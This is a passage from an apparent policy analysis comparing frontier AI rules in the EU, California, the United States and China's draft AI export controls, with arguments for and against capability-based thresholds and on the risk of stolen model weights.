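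Six companies also signed a voluntary one-page White House accord on 29 September, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year.

### China's draft export controls

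On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a list of exports that need a licence or are forbidden. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced Technologies* (2026) sets out the draft in detail. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a model that meets any one of three tests:

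- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities

According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, but four, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk points out that a company could design a model slightly under that size, and that the ranking test is vague because the draft doesn't name a ranking body.

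Other entries depend on a model's data or function. The draft would forbid the export of AI that generates malicious code and meets certain thresholds. It would require a licence for AI that is good at finding software flaws, and for models trained on what China classes as "important data". The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains that this last entry does not apply if such data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and the company meets several other conditions. A developer could therefore avoid that entry by filtering its training data, though the model might still need a licence because of its size.

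Whether a company needs a licence also depends on how it delivers the model.

| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Not an export |
| As a lightweight version on a device | Not an export |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | An export, with an automatic licence possible |
| As weights that a foreign customer runs itself | An export that needs a licence |
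| As an open release | An automatic licence possible; technology already public is exempt |

The draft makes more sense as a way of protecting valuable technology while supporting China's open-source developers than as a way of preventing misuse. Under the last two rows, a company would need a licence to give its weights to one foreign bank, but could get one automatically if it gave them to everyone. ChinaTalk reads the rules on large models mainly as protection of intellectual property, and those on hacking mainly as a matter of state security. The ministry gives both safety and support for open-source work as reasons, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

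The automatic licences would apply only to restricted technologies, not forbidden ones. That gives Chinese developers a reason to reduce a model's hacking ability before publishing it, as Moonshot and Tencent did. But it isn't clear when a general model would count as a forbidden generator of malicious code.

The controls were still a proposal in early December, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week, so registration doesn't seem to have delayed them much.

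### How well the pattern fits

| | What triggers the duty | What satisfies it | Published weights | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Any measures that make the risk acceptable | Covered, with safeguards suited to open release | Developer must guard against theft and report it |
| California | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for large companies | Publishing a safety framework and following it | Covered when the developer releases them | Large developers must describe their security; theft is reportable only if someone is hurt |
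| United States | Government tests of hacking ability | Early access, which is voluntary | No restriction | No binding duty on the developer |
| China (draft) | Size, computing, ranking, data or function | A licence, or serving the model without exporting it | Automatic licence possible, then exempt | No duty to guard weights |

The EU's rules fit the pattern best. California's rules use a similar trigger but let developers decide what is safe enough. The US order comes closest to measuring dangerous capability itself, but it imposes no duty on developers. China's draft licensing rule doesn't apply to a company that keeps a restricted model on its own servers in China, because the company isn't exporting anything.

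### The case for this design

If laws or orders apply once a model reaches a certain capability, a government can act before anyone is harmed. Ding and Anderson report that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told an audience in Hong Kong that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a threshold where they could do harm. If a government waits for evidence of misuse, the model's weights may already be public by the time it acts.

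The argument for letting developers choose their safeguards is that the best safeguard varies by subject, which was O'Keefe's point about models and systems. A law that required developers to remove hacking ability would have denied defenders the help they got from Mythos Preview. Developers might also have been unable to obey it without making their models worse at programming. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 partly because the bill relied on disclosure instead of prescribing technical measures. Anthropic benefits from that flexibility, but the evidence from Kimi K3.1 Pro supports the argument for it.

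### The case against it

Some critics think these rules focus too much on the model. Governor Gavin Newsom made this argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, and warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold but much lighter duties.

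Biological models show why his warning matters. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold. Evo 2 is far bigger, with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion letters of training data. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is still below the threshold. Such models may not count as general-purpose anyway. Their developers filtered the training data although none of these laws required it.

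Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio makes a related criticism of the White House accord. In MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, he says that most discussions of AI governance centre on models and neglect where they run, what data they can reach and what happens when they fail. Illumio sells products for containing break-ins, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but the attacks with ARTEX support it because they relied on weaknesses in the targets' own systems.

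Other critics worry that developers can satisfy the rules too easily. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the June order, argues that governments shouldn't accept AI systems on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. Bill Wright of the storage company Everpure told MeriTalk that auditors need records of what data a company trained its models on and how the models changed. Without these, an auditor could test a classifier but couldn't check a developer's claim that it had filtered dangerous material out of its training data.

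A more serious problem is that a developer may comply by restricting access to a model, and someone may then steal the weights. The stolen copy would still have the capability that triggered the duty, without the classifiers the developer used to meet it. The EU's Code partly deals with this by requiring security as well as safeguards. But it lets each company decide which attackers to defend against, and few companies say they could stop a determined state.

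Rules based on size also give developers little reason to remove dangerous knowledge. A 2.8-trillion-parameter model needs a Chinese export licence, and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations falls under SB 53, whether or not either model contains virology knowledge. A regulator could keep the size threshold for deciding which models to examine, then ask for less security and monitoring when tests show that a developer has removed an ability and that fine-tuning doesn't easily restore it. In biology, where filtering training data reduces general ability only slightly, this would give developers a reason to use a control that still offers some protection if the weights leak.
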